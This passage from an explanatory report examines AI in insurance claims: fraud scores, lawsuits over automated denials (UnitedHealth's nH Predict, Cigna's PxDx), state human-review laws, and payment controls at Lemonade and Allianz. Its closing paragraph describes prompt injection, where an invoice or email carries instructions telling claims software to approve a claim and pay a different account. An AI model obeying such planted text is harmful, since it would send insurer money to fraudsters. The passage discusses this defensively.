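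The plaintiffs had to make their allegations without seeing the software. In February 2024 a magistrate judge wrote that neither they nor the court knew whether the alleged tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". He told the parties to identify the tools before examining their effects. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, the parties were still gathering evidence in February 2026, more than three years after the suit began. The court had not certified a class or decided whether State Farm had discriminated.

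In a separate case, the property company Connectors Realty Group accuses State Farm of presuming fraud in claims from Black-majority zip codes in Illinois. Bloomberg Law's *State Farm Loses Bid to End Insured's Discrimination Claims* (2024) reports that a federal judge refused to rule for the insurer before trial.

### Fraud analysts working with a model

A fraud score can help an analyst work faster and reject fewer honest people. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues tested this with three professional fraud analysts and real purchases from an online retailer, about 15% of which were fraudulent. The analysts could approve a purchase, reject it or pass it to a senior colleague.

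The reviewers wrongly treated 18.7% of honest purchases as fraud when they saw only the purchase details, and 12.0% when they also saw the model's score. Their average decision time fell from 79 to 51 seconds with the score, partly because they passed on fewer cases. But they caught only about half of the frauds with or without the score, and even with it, more than half of the purchases they judged fraudulent were honest.

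The researchers then added explanations listing the six details that most affected each score. These made the analysts slower and more confident, but not measurably better at the task. Explanations built from random or irrelevant details, such as the last two digits of an internet address, led to similar decisions. An insurer that asks investigators whether they like the explanations could therefore easily conclude that the explanations help, even if they don't improve decisions.

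An earlier experiment with the same analysts reached a different conclusion about the score. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, found that the analysts were most accurate with the purchase details alone. The score made them faster but much less accurate, and explanations restored only part of the lost accuracy. Half of the purchases in that test were fraudulent, far more than analysts normally see. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest this may explain some of the difference.

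The later test was more realistic, so its result deserves more weight, but neither test is conclusive for insurers. Both used the same three people, who saw the score only after they had practised without it. The purchases also involved much less material than an injury claim. An insurer should run its own test with a realistic share of fraud, and could also measure which investigators are most accurate on which flags, as Alves and colleagues did with simulated analysts.

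The analysts said in interviews that they wanted more context, such as how the highlighted details compared with past decisions. For an investigator, "late treatment: +12 points" is less useful than the date of the accident, the date of the first medical visit and links to both records. The investigator can check the dates and may find that the first available appointment was three weeks away.

### Photographs and documents made with AI

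Image generators have made it easier to fabricate evidence for a claim. Aviva says a growing number of claims, particularly motor claims, include AI-generated images or manipulated documents, but it doesn't give a figure. Australian insurers are working together against doctored photographs and invented paperwork, and say their defences have not kept pace (Insurance Business, *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together*, 2026). US industry executives gave a similar warning at a conference in Las Vegas (Insurance Business, *AI-assisted fraud is surging, and insurers are scrambling to keep up*, 2026). *'Connected data is transforming the fight against fraud'* (Cawley, 2026) covers another report that AI is driving a rise in fake claims.

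These accounts agree on the direction of change but are poor evidence of its scale. Insurers can count only the fakes they detect, and a rise in that number may partly reflect better detection. The tools may also tempt people who would never stage an accident. Karl Parr, a claims director at Axa, has warned that AI-assisted claims could normalise fraud (Hughes, 2026, *Axa’s Parr warns AI-assisted claims risk normalising fraud*).

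Claimants may use AI for honest reasons, such as translating a letter or tidying up a description of the accident. A forensic tool can detect editing but not intent to deceive, and because fakes are probably a small share of all photographs, many of its alarms will be false. The handler should therefore look for evidence outside the suspicious file, for example by asking for the original photograph or sending someone to inspect the car.

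Independent evidence of this kind decided a case described by Aviva, in which people who had deliberately caused a collision claimed £470,000 for injuries and car hire. The case collapsed when video showed that none of the witnesses in court had been at the collision.

### From a flag to a decision

The table below suggests who should be allowed to take each step.

| Step | Who may take it |
|---|---|
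| Score claims, find links and request a missing document | Software |
| Pause a payment for up to one working day on a concrete sign, such as one photograph used under several names | Software |
| Clear a flag that has an obvious explanation | Claims handler |
| Refer the claim to the special investigation unit or hold its payment for longer | Claims handler or investigator, with a written reason |
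| Extend a hold beyond its limit | Supervisor, on new evidence |
| Refuse the claim for fraud | A second person who has not seen the score, after the investigator has presented the evidence |

Suppose a model flags the driver with the sore neck because she first saw a doctor three weeks after the accident. The handler should write down a specific question, such as why she waited, and what would answer it. The handler might be able to clear the flag in five minutes by checking her appointment record. If not, the investigator needs evidence about this claim, because a high score shows only that the claim resembles earlier suspicious ones. The insurer should never cite the score as proof of fraud.

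She also needs a real chance to answer. The insurer should tell her in plain language what it wants explained, confirm that the message reached her, and offer a phone call if she has trouble with letters. It should not treat silence as an admission. A handler can ask about the three weeks without revealing the score or the rule behind it, which addresses any worry insurers may have that giving reasons would teach fraudsters how the model works.

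Each hold should have an end date. In the base-rate example, holding every flagged claim for 60 days would make the 490 honest claimants wait a total of 29,400 days, compared with 4,900 days under a 10-day limit. The right limit depends on the claim, since an investigator can check a reused photograph faster than a disputed medical history. When the hold expires, the claim should return to normal handling unless a supervisor extends the hold because of new evidence. During the hold, the insurer should pay any part of the claim that is not in doubt.

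If the investigator clears the claim, the insurer should remove the flag from the claimant's record, or her next claim may look suspicious because of this one. It must also send the correction to any outside company or shared database that received the flag. The insurer still needs to know how often its flags are wrong, so it can keep a separate copy for audits, without her name and where claims handlers can't see it. The training data should record the claim as investigated and honest.

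The insurer should compare how often it flags claims from different groups, how long it holds those claims, how much paperwork it asks for and what share of flags it later clears. Suppose investigators clear 70% of flags on white claimants and 85% of flags on Black claimants. Then the model is probably flagging Black claimants on weaker evidence, or investigators are treating the two groups differently. Insurers may not record race, and estimating it from names and addresses introduces errors, but estimates can still reveal large gaps.

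Storms allow a more direct comparison because they damage similar homes on the same day. Wynn could compare her claim only with the one next door, but an insurer can compare neighbours' claims across thousands of streets. The plaintiffs in *Huskey* want the court to order State Farm to monitor or audit its tools for discriminatory effects. Bailey reports that nearly a third of health insurers in an NAIC survey did not regularly test their models for bias.

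### Fraud, speed and premiums

Insurers reply that slow reviews let organised fraud through and that honest customers pay for it. Aviva's head of claims counter-fraud, Pete Ward, says fraud "drives up the cost of insurance for everyone". The company valued its suspect claims for 2025 at £233 million, or about £12,700 each. It called the total a record, but the figure includes the Direct Line brands for the first time and measures suspected fraud, not proven losses.

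Cost is a weak reason to skip human review of fraud flags. At $300 each, reviewing the 650 flags in the base-rate example would cost $195,000. Confirming 144 frauds of $8,000 each would save $1.15 million, nearly six times as much. Without any fraud checks, the 160 frauds that the model flags would cost $1.28 million, or $6.40 per policy if one policyholder in 20 claims each year. Real fraud may cost more, but all policyholders share that loss, while a wrongly accused claimant bears the harm of the accusation alone.

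Speed is a better argument, because an organised group can submit many claims before an investigator notices the connection, and recovering money after payment is difficult. Zurich's UK head of claims fraud also warns that fraudsters are learning more about the claims process (McGee, 2026, *Zurich warns fraudsters are getting better at exploiting 'weak' spots*). These risks justify the one-day automatic pause and a rota of investigators who can look at urgent flags the next working day, but not leaving hundreds of unrelated claims on hold until someone has time to read them.

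Much of the fraud Aviva now sees is less urgent than a crime ring. The company says motor fraud is moving away from staged collisions towards exaggerated repair, car hire and injury costs. A handler can usually question an inflated bill without stopping the rest of the claim. But Aviva also says it rejects entire home claims if it finds exaggeration in them. A wrong finding about one item could therefore deny an honest family its entire payment, so the insurer needs strong evidence that the claimant meant to deceive it, not just a bill that looks too high.

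## Should AI ever deny or reduce a claim?

Insurers refuse most claims because they decide that the policy excludes the loss, that a treatment is unnecessary or that a repair should cost less, not because of fraud. AI can help a handler prepare such a decision, but a person should always make it. Insurers can let software approve many claims with less risk. It is harder to make sure that the person who refuses a claim really decides it, and several lawsuits and state laws now deal with that problem.

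### The case for approve-only automation

Under approve-only automation, software may pay a claim in full but must send every other claim to a person. The rule treats mistaken payments and mistaken refusals differently because an insurer can absorb a mistaken payment and has a strong incentive to look for it, whereas one claimant bears the whole loss from a mistaken refusal.

A refusal also needs more evidence than a payment. To approve a claim for a burst pipe, software needs to find that the policy covers sudden leaks and that this leak was probably sudden. Before refusing it, the insurer should rule out other explanations that would require it to pay, including some that nobody has raised. The legal duty to investigate reasonably before refusing a claim reflects this difference.

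Having a person review every denial is affordable when most claims are payable. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public health plan for older and disabled people, insurers made nearly 50 million prior authorization decisions in 2023 and denied 3.2 million requests (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*). If a doctor earning $180 an hour spent ten minutes on each denial, the reviews would cost $96 million, or about $1.90 for each request received.

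### Where the rule can fail

Wrong approvals still cost somebody money. In a self-insured health plan, the employer pays for the care and an insurer only administers the claims, so the insurer has less reason to catch overpayments. Emerson (2026) reports in *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth* that six employers are suing UnitedHealth over alleged improper approvals and undisclosed fees. Whether or not software is to blame in those cases, an insurer that automates approvals should audit a sample of them. In health care, a wrong approval can also expose a patient to a risky treatment she doesn't need.

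The rule can also influence the handlers who decide the remaining claims. Suppose 500 of 10,000 claims are not payable. Software approves 8,500 claims, including 50 of these, and sends the other 1,500 to handlers. The handlers' queue then contains 450 claims that should not be paid, or 30%, compared with 5% of all claims. Handlers soon learn to suspect the claims they receive, even if the software shows no recommendation, and they may be too quick to refuse some of the 1,050 valid ones. The insurer can weaken this signal by adding to the queue some unmarked claims that the software would have approved.

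A ban on automated denials may also lead an insurer to refuse claims by other means. Software could ask for the same document three times, leave the claim in a queue or offer $4,000 on an $8,000 injury. Any rule about denials must therefore also cover reductions and delays. Reductions are the hardest to define. If a homeowner sends photographs of her roof without naming a price, and software values the damage at $9,000, the insurer can say it paid the full amount. She should be able to see the estimate and object to it. If she objects, a person should decide the amount.

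A sufficiently accurate model may make better decisions than a tired handler, as some insurers might argue, and a reviewer who overturns correct denials adds to everyone's premiums. But a reviewer can only confirm a proposed denial or replace it with a payment, so review can't leave the claimant worse off than automatic denial would, except through delay. The insurer can limit the delay by setting a deadline, after which a supervisor must decide or, for small amounts, the insurer pays.

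### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in November 2023, concerns who decides when a patient's cover ends. Gene Lokken, who was 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, a long-standing critic of the industry, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

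UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth supplies a tool, nH Predict, that compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates how much care the patient will need after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates instead of doctors' judgement and threatened to fire employees who didn't follow them. Potter also cites press reports of internal documents in which naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, so a doctor would have little room to disagree unless the target applied only to averages.

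UnitedHealth Group describes something close to approve-only automation. According to its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who may approve care but not deny it. They refer each doubtful case to one of about 122 medical directors, all doctors. The company says these doctors decide each case individually and never rely on nH Predict to deny care.

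However, coordinators do use nH Predict to help choose when to check whether a patient still needs to be in a nursing facility. The company says coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgement. But if the tool suggests day 17 instead of day 24, a coordinator may check a week earlier, and a doctor may end the cover a week earlier. A model can therefore affect denials even if the doctor never sees its output.

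No court has decided which account is right. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota took the plaintiffs' allegations as true, as judges must at that stage. It dismissed five of their seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two contract claims survived because UnitedHealth promised in its policy documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make the decisions. The court must decide whether the company kept that promise, not whether its use of AI was reasonable.

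Patients normally have to complete a four-level Medicare appeals process before they can sue. None of the plaintiffs had done so, but the court excused them. They had alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that reached the late stages so that no case could get to court.

In March 2026, the same court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over much more of its internal material. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) covers documents about how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, how the company evaluates its care coordinators, and what its AI Review Board did. The company may withhold the source code and the data. The court left the main question, whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, for later in the case.

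It also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase justifies a closer look, but it alone can't show how much the software contributed, because UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's staff and software at the same time.

The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, and the case has a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027 (Elkins, 2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*). Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a class action based on nearly identical allegations, and Potter described it as still defending that suit in September 2026. The Humana suit concerns the same tool but adds little evidence about how it works.

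### Cigna and PxDx

A doctor was at least formally involved in each denial made with Cigna's PxDx system, which checks whether the procedure on a bill matches a diagnosis that Cigna accepts for it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used the system to deny over 300,000 payment requests in two months without opening the patients' files. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents.

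At that speed, the doctors needed only 100 hours for all 300,000 refusals. Spending ten minutes on each refusal would have taken 50,000 hours, or nearly 150 doctors working full time for the two months. At $180 an hour, the cost would have risen from $18,000 to $9 million. The extra cost would be worthwhile for expensive treatments, but for a $25 test, the insurer would do better to pay the bill or ask the clinic to correct the code.

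In court, Cigna called the article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits misunderstand how PxDx works and when the company uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". That is partly an argument about words, and a patient who receives an unexpected bill is no better off because the software used a simple list of codes. But the definition could determine whether a law on AI applies.

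In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, six patients say that the company's doctors denied claims "en masse without meaningful medical review" (*Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, 2025). According to Mondaq, their examples include treatments that Cigna refused as medically unnecessary and claims it refused over coding errors. In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California narrowed the case in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*. Cigna's summary of the ruling says the court dismissed every plaintiff's claim for denied benefits, as well as three plaintiffs' further claims under federal benefits law and California's unfair competition law.

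The other three can continue with those further claims. The case was still open in August 2026, when both sides asked for later deadlines in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The court has not ruled on whether the reviews were adequate or the denials correct.

### What appeal reversals can and cannot show

The *Lokken* plaintiffs allege that over 90% of UnitedHealth's claim denials are reversed on appeal. That figure covers only the denials that were appealed, so it is not a "90% error rate" for nH Predict, as some social media posts claim. According to Potter, the complaint alleges that about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to about 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no information about whether the other 99,800 denials were correct.

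The figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole are more informative because more people appealed. Patients or their doctors challenged about 384,000 (12%) of the 3.2 million denials in 2023 and won more than 80% of the time. Insurers later approved at least 307,000 requests they had first refused, or nearly 10% of all denials. The share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 10%, if every unchallenged denial was correct, to about 80%, if unchallenged denials were wrong as often as challenged ones, and the appeal data can't narrow that range.

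People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would put the true figure below 80%. But a very sick or confused patient may have a strong case and still not appeal. Appeal rates vary widely between types of denial. PBS reported that customers appealed only about 0.2% of more than 49 million health insurance denials in 2021. The Medicare Advantage rate is higher, possibly because it concerns requests for treatment, and a doctor who still wants to treat the patient may help with the appeal.

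An insurer may reverse a reasonable decision, for example because the patient sent a new scan or because it expects the dispute to cost more than the treatment. Even when the first decision was wrong, a reversal doesn't show that software caused the mistake. Across the market, Medicare Advantage insurers lose over 80% of appeals, so a similar figure for one insurer doesn't show that its tool is worse than other insurers' methods.

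In 2023 a congressional committee chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, cited an 80% reversal rate for prior authorization denials in a letter to Cigna about PxDx. ProPublica quotes her as writing that the figures would suggest patients were paying for care that Cigna should cover, "if these figures are at all illustrative". The 80% rate was a good reason to ask Cigna for its own data, but it did not measure PxDx.

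An insurer could estimate its real error rate by having independent clinicians re-decide a random sample of denials that nobody appealed. If they reviewed 400 denials using the original records and found 60 wrong, the estimated error rate would be 15%, with a plausible range of about 12% to 19%. The insurer should then pay those 60 patients without waiting for them to ask.

### How state laws define human involvement

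Several US states now require a person to be involved when a health insurer refuses to cover care. The laws differ in what they forbid software to do and how much they require of the person.

| Law | In force from | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | 1 January 2025 | AI may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other competent clinician must decide, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. |
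| Texas SB 815 | 1 September 2025 | An automated system may not make an adverse determination, "wholly or partly". |
| Maryland HB 820 | 1 October 2025 | AI may not deny, delay or modify care, and may not base a determination on group data alone. |
| Nebraska LB 77 | 1 January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. |
| Arizona HB 2175 | 1 July 2026 | A medical director must personally review each medical necessity denial, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. |

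A law on AI in claim denials should specify the work a human reviewer must do as well as the reviewer's qualifications. Suppose a doctor signs 300 denials prepared by software without opening any of the files. A law that only bans AI as the sole basis for a denial might not stop this, because the insurer could argue that the doctor's judgement was another basis. Requiring a licensed clinician doesn't help either, since the doctor has a licence. But the doctor would break a rule that requires the reviewer to consider the patient's own history or to exercise independent judgement.

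Texas has the strictest wording. Read literally, the word "partly" in its law could bar a doctor from relying on an AI recommendation to refuse care, although the law still allows software for administrative support and fraud detection. Such a bar would keep doctors from approving AI denials without scrutiny, but it might also deprive careful reviewers of useful help. California allows more assistance but requires the tool to take the patient's own circumstances into account, so an estimate based only on how long similar patients stayed in a nursing facility would not meet its standard.

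These laws leave gaps. Laws limited to medical necessity do not stop software from refusing a claim because a form is incomplete or the plan excludes a service, and the patient may owe as much as after a medical necessity denial. Federal law also prevents state rules from applying to many Medicare Advantage and employer plans. None of the five laws applies to auto or home insurance.

### Florida's HB 527

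Florida came close to adopting a broader rule. House Bill 527 would have applied to most kinds of insurance, including property and motor, as well as to workers' compensation and health maintenance organisations (health plans with their own networks of doctors). The House passed it 108 to 0 on 5 March 2026, but it died in the Senate Rules Committee on 13 March, according to the Florida House's bill history. It would have taken effect on 1 July.

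The final House text, Florida House of Representatives' *An act relating to mandatory human reviews of insurance claim denials* (2026), let AI recommend approving, denying or reducing a claim. Only a "qualified human professional", meaning someone with legal authority to adjust or deny that claim, could decide to deny or reduce it. Before doing so, this person had to:

- analyse the facts and the policy independently of any AI system;
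- review the accuracy of the AI's output;
- determine that the policy did not require the payment.

A signature after 1.2 seconds could hardly satisfy the first requirement. But the bill did not require the person to analyse the claim before seeing the AI's recommendation, and experiments suggest that the order affects people's judgement. It also did not require a doctor for medical decisions.

The insurer also had to record who made the decision, when and on what basis, including any information from an AI system. The denial letter had to contain an email address, a phone number, a business address and an identifier for the decision-maker, along with a statement that AI was not the sole basis for the decision. The claimant would have learned little from that statement, because it would be true whether AI had done nothing or nearly everything.

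As the bill advanced, legislators extended it to workers' compensation and health maintenance organisations but narrowed its requirement for human review. The original version covered "denying or adjusting" a claim, according to an early analysis by the Florida House of Representatives, so it might have required human review of approvals too. A committee then limited the requirement to full denials, partial denials and reduced payments, which sensibly left insurers free to pay simple claims automatically. But unlike California's law, the bill never covered delays. It also didn't define a reduction, so it might not have applied to the $9,000 roof estimate.

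Insurance Journal's *Florida House Panel Passes Bill Requiring Human Touch on Claims Denials* (2025) reported that an early version of the bill would have made insurers name the person who denied a claim. The committee replaced the name in the denial letter with an identifier, which protects staff from harassment while still letting a regulator trace the decision. The final text also dropped the word "algorithm" from the committee's version. The definition of AI remained broad, but an insurer with a simple code-matching system would have had more room to argue that the bill didn't apply.

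Workers' compensation carriers faced modest penalties. A Florida House of Representatives staff analysis put the maximum fine at $10,000 for all non-wilful violations arising from the same action, and $100,000 for wilful ones. If a carrier skipped the review on 1,000 denials and a regulator treated them as one action, the fine would be at most $10 per denial, or $100 if the violations were wilful, which may be less than the cost of a proper review.

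The bill's sponsor, Hillary Cassel, a lawyer who represents policyholders, said nobody in Florida should have a claim denied "based solely on an automated output". Hospital and doctors' associations supported her. Three insurance industry groups opposed the bill, saying it could make claims harder to resolve quickly and that existing law already required fair handling, according to *Florida House panel approves insurance AI restriction proposal* (Saunders, 2025). Associated Industries of Florida, a business lobby, argued in its *Daily Legislative Brief from March 5, 2026* (2026) that extra documents and manual reviews would slow claims and raise costs.

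Each side had money at stake, since hospitals and doctors submit claims and insurers pay them. The argument about speed is weak against the final version of the bill, which did not slow automatic approvals. The argument about cost is stronger, but neither side gave a figure in these accounts, and House staff called the cost "indeterminate". Suppose an insurer handles 100,000 claims a year and denies or reduces 10,000 of them. If the bill adds 30 minutes of a handler's time to each of those 10,000, at $60 an hour, the insurer would spend an extra $300,000 a year, or $3 for each of the 100,000 claims.

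The objection that existing law is enough would be stronger if regulators could already see how insurers use AI. Florida's insurance commissioner, Michael Yaworsky, told senators he wanted disclosure, auditing and a person who understands the system, though he did not go as far as Cassel. His proposals would help regulators find a faulty model but would not by themselves ensure that anyone had read a particular claimant's file.

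### A design for adverse decisions

An insurer can adopt stronger safeguards than these laws require. Suppose a homeowner claims $12,000 for water damage, and her policy excludes leaks lasting more than 14 days. The plumber's report mentions "old corrosion", and the software recommends refusing the claim.

A named handler with authority to pay the full $12,000 should decide the claim. If the handler can refuse the claim alone but needs a supervisor's approval to pay it, refusing is easier. The insurer should make paying and refusing equally easy, and should not reward staff for matching the software's predictions or for the number of claims they refuse.

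The handler needs the full file, including the photographs, the plumber's original report and the homeowner's account, and should read it and note a provisional view before opening the recommendation. The insurer's system should record which documents the handler opened, and when. Keeping a document open for a long time doesn't prove that the handler read it carefully, but the record would show whether a handler refused a claim before opening the file.

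Next, the handler should check the facts against the exclusion, which applies only if the leak lasted more than 14 days. The corrosion shows that the pipe was old but not how long it leaked, so the report doesn't justify a refusal. The handler could ask for recent water bills or phone the plumber. If the bills show high water use for two months, the handler has evidence for the exclusion, but if they show a jump in the last three days, the insurer should pay.

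If the handler refuses the claim, the letter should quote the exclusion, give the dates and water readings behind the decision, and say what could change it, such as proof that a garden tap caused the high use. The claimant can contest reasons like these much more easily than "damage not covered". The letter should also explain what the software and the handler each did, for example that the software summarised the plumber's report and suggested a refusal, and that the handler then checked the water bills.

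The same process should apply when the insurer pays less than she claimed. If it accepts $9,000 of the $12,000, it should pay that amount at once and explain, item by item, why it didn't pay the other $3,000. For a difference of a few dollars, a one-line explanation and a quick way to object are enough.

Good records also help when someone questions many decisions at once. In *Lokken*, UnitedHealth objected that thousands of current and former employees were involved in ending patients' cover. The court ordered it to identify the staff involved in denials for 300 potential class members, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. An insurer that records the decision-maker for every denial could easily produce such a list.

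An appeal should go to someone who took no part in the first decision, has the power to reverse it, and does not rely on the same AI output. If the first handler used an AI summary that left out the garden tap, a second handler who reads the same summary will probably make the same mistake. Running the model again is no more independent than reusing its summary. The second handler should start from the original documents and anything the homeowner has added, and read the first decision only after forming a view.

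An appeal may come too late to help a patient who is already receiving treatment, so the insurer should also keep paying for the treatment at least until it has decided the first appeal. If the patient wins, the insurer should not be able to deny the treatment again unless the patient's condition has changed and a doctor who has examined the current records explains the change in writing.

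## What should stand between an AI decision and the money?

Approving a claim and paying it are separate steps, and a correct approval can still be followed by a payment error. Software can approve many small claims without a handler, but the software that approves a claim should not also control the payment. A separate payment system should check the payee, account and amount, and limit how much money can leave before a person notices a fault.

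### Why releasing a payment is a financial control

To approve $2,400 for the damaged bumper, a handler or a model has to assess the policy, the accident and the cost of the repair. Whoever releases the money needs to know whether the account belongs to the repair shop, whether the insurer has already paid, and whether somebody with enough authority approved the amount.

Suppose a thief poses as the repair shop and emails the insurer new bank details. The insurer sends $2,400 to the thief and still owes the shop $2,400. A second review of the claim would not have helped, because the decision to pay was right.

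Companies have long given approval and payment to different employees, since a person who could do both could invent a claim and pay themselves. A programming fault or an intruder can also make software send money wrongly. Splitting the work between two systems protects the insurer only if they rely on different information. If both take the bank details from the same altered record, the second will repeat the first one's mistake.

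The NAIC draft questionnaire asks insurers to discuss AI systems that directly generate a material financial transaction. It also suggests asking how insurers assess a system's autonomy and reversibility. Insurers should judge materiality by the day's total, because 2,000 payments of $600 come to $1.2 million even if each payment is immaterial on its own.

### Lemonade's automatic payments

In 2016 the US insurer Lemonade approved and paid a claim in three seconds, making approval and payment practically one step. According to Lemonade, its claims bot, AI Jim, compared the claim with the policy, ran 18 anti-fraud algorithms, approved the claim and sent the bank instructions to pay $729.

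By the end of 2025, software was handling about 55% of Lemonade's claims from start to finish, according to the insurer's annual report to investors, *Form 10-K*. The customer records a video about the loss and enters bank details after completing the report. If Lemonade approves the claim, it sends the money straight to that account. It pays many simple theft claims and standard pet claims almost instantly, but in many cases a person reviews the incident first. Some property damage and liability claims take longer. The claims software, AI Jim, passes a claim to an employee if it isn't authorised to settle it or detects a concern.

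The same document says that AI Jim often pays or declines claims within seconds, but Lemonade (2021) had promised never to let AI reject claims automatically. Both statements could be true if, for example, a fixed rule rather than AI declines claims below the deductible. A claimant would see no difference, and a fixed rule can also be wrong.

Lemonade's *Shareholder Letter Q2 2026* (2026) reports that handling claims cost 5% of premiums, down from 13% in 2022 and below the industry average of about 9%. The company attributes this partly to higher rates of instant claims in pet and renters insurance. But the measure covers only processing, and an overpaid claim costs no more to process than a correct one. The overpayment appears elsewhere in the accounts. Lemonade's annual report lists overpaying claims because of faulty algorithms among the company's business risks.

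The Illinois Department of Insurance's *Market Conduct Examination Report* (2025) includes a review of 109 paid pet claims at Lemonade from January 2021 to September 2022. In 35 of them, Lemonade had paid too much or too little, or had not dealt with every item on the invoice. In 23 of the 109, it had wrongly explained a partial denial or misstated an item or amount. The examiners did not report how many of these claims were automated or how large the errors were, and the company's software has probably changed since. Still, pet claims are among the first that insurers automate, and these results suggest that vet invoices with several items are harder to process than they look.

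### Project Nemo and Allianz's other systems

The German insurer Allianz kept a person between the software and the money when it launched Project Nemo in Australia in July 2025. Nemo handles claims under AUD 500 for food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven AI agents:

- A planner starts the work and a cyber agent oversees data security.
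- A coverage agent checks the policy, and a weather agent checks whether there was a storm.
- A fraud agent looks for warning signs, and a payout agent works out the amount.
- An audit agent summarises the others' decisions for an employee, who decides whether to pay.

The software takes less than five minutes to get a claim to that employee. The whole claim now takes a few hours or a day instead of several days, so most of that time presumably passes after the software has finished.

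In that 2025 account, a manager says that "payout decisions are never automated". Allianz's later *For People. For Pets. For Trust* says only that experienced handlers receive potential rejections and that staff learn to challenge the AI's recommendations. If a person now sees only the rejections, Nemo has become an approve-only system, and the insurer needs other controls on its payments. The two accounts don't show whether this has happened. The size of the time saving is also uncertain. Allianz first reported an 80% reduction as achieved, but Allianz Australia (2026) later wrote that the system "has the potential" to deliver it.

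Allianz goes further in German pet insurance, where it says it fully automated 49.7% of claims in 2025 and paid simple ones within a few hours. Software reads the invoice, compares details such as the date and policy number with the insurer's data, and sends uncertain cases to a person. The company calls its oversight "human-in-the-loop" but defines this as people who monitor the AI and can intervene. That definition describes human-on-the-loop oversight, in which a person may never see a particular payment.

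For motor and property claims, Allianz uses a tool called Insurance Copilot, which makes recommendations but leaves decisions about coverage and payouts to handlers. Claim size doesn't fully explain these differences, since a vet's bill can easily exceed AUD 500.

Allianz is considering similar agents for travel delays, simple motor claims and property damage. Travel delays would suit them best because flight records can confirm a delay independently of the claimant, just as weather records can confirm a storm. A photograph of a damaged ceiling comes from the claimant, and there may be no outside record to check it against.

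### Limits on automatic payments

An insurer can restrict automatic payments in several ways, but none catches every problem. The example settings below are for an insurer that pays small home and motor claims automatically.

| Control | Possible setting | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted claim types | Spoiled food and windscreens only | A claim that software put in the wrong category |
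| Amount limit | $1,000 per claim | Many small errors |
| Payee check | The name must match the account | A thief who opened an account in the claimant's name |
| Duplicate check | No second payment for the same invoice | An invoice resubmitted with a new number |
| Daily cap | $1.3 million in total, with lower caps for each claim type | Errors too small to change the total much |
| Short hold | One working day after a change of bank details | A fraud that nobody reports in time |
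| Stop switch | Halts every automatic payment | A fault that nobody has noticed |

If software can pay up to $1,000 without human approval, that limit should apply to the whole claim. Otherwise, the software could pay $2,400 in three instalments of $800. Claimants may also learn what the limit is. If far more claims arrive for $990 than for $1,010, staff should check a sample of those just below the limit.

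Duplicate payments often happen because the bank's reply to a payment instruction gets lost and the payment system sends the instruction again. If every payment has its own reference number, the bank or the insurer can recognise the second instruction and refuse it.

The stop switch must work in the payment system, because turning off the model that approves claims would not stop payments already in the queue. Any claims supervisor on duty should be able to use it, including at weekends, but only a senior manager who knows what went wrong should be able to restart automated payments. Staff must still be able to pay urgent claims by hand while automated payments are stopped, and the insurer should test this in advance.

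### Who can change the account, and who can send the money

A change of bank details deserves more suspicion than almost anything else in a small claim. The insurer should hold the payment until someone has confirmed the change by calling a phone number the insurer already had, because a number in the email requesting the change may belong to a thief.

If an insurer asks for a bank account only when the customer claims, as Lemonade does, somebody who has stolen the customer's login could enter their own account just before the insurer sends the money. Lemonade's customers pay for policies by credit or debit card, so it may have no earlier account number to compare. Such an insurer can ask the bank whether the name matches the account, where banks offer that service, and briefly hold the payment if the customer's phone or password has also just changed. Suppliers need the same checks, since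 Lemonade's staff can send out a supplier and pay it "at the push of a button", according to the annual report.

The approval software and the payment system need separate credentials (logins or digital keys). The approval software should be able to request a payment but have no access to the bank. The payment system should be able to pay an approved request but not create one or change its amount. Neither should be able to raise its own limits, and changing those limits should require two people.

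This separation is especially important when an AI agent reads documents from claimants. An invoice or email can contain instructions that a dishonest sender wrote for the software, such as to approve the claim and use a different account. Language models can't reliably distinguish instructions they should follow from text they should only read. A model can also misread an honest document, for example by reading $190.00 as $19,000. An agent with unrestricted access to the bank could turn either mistake directly into a payment.

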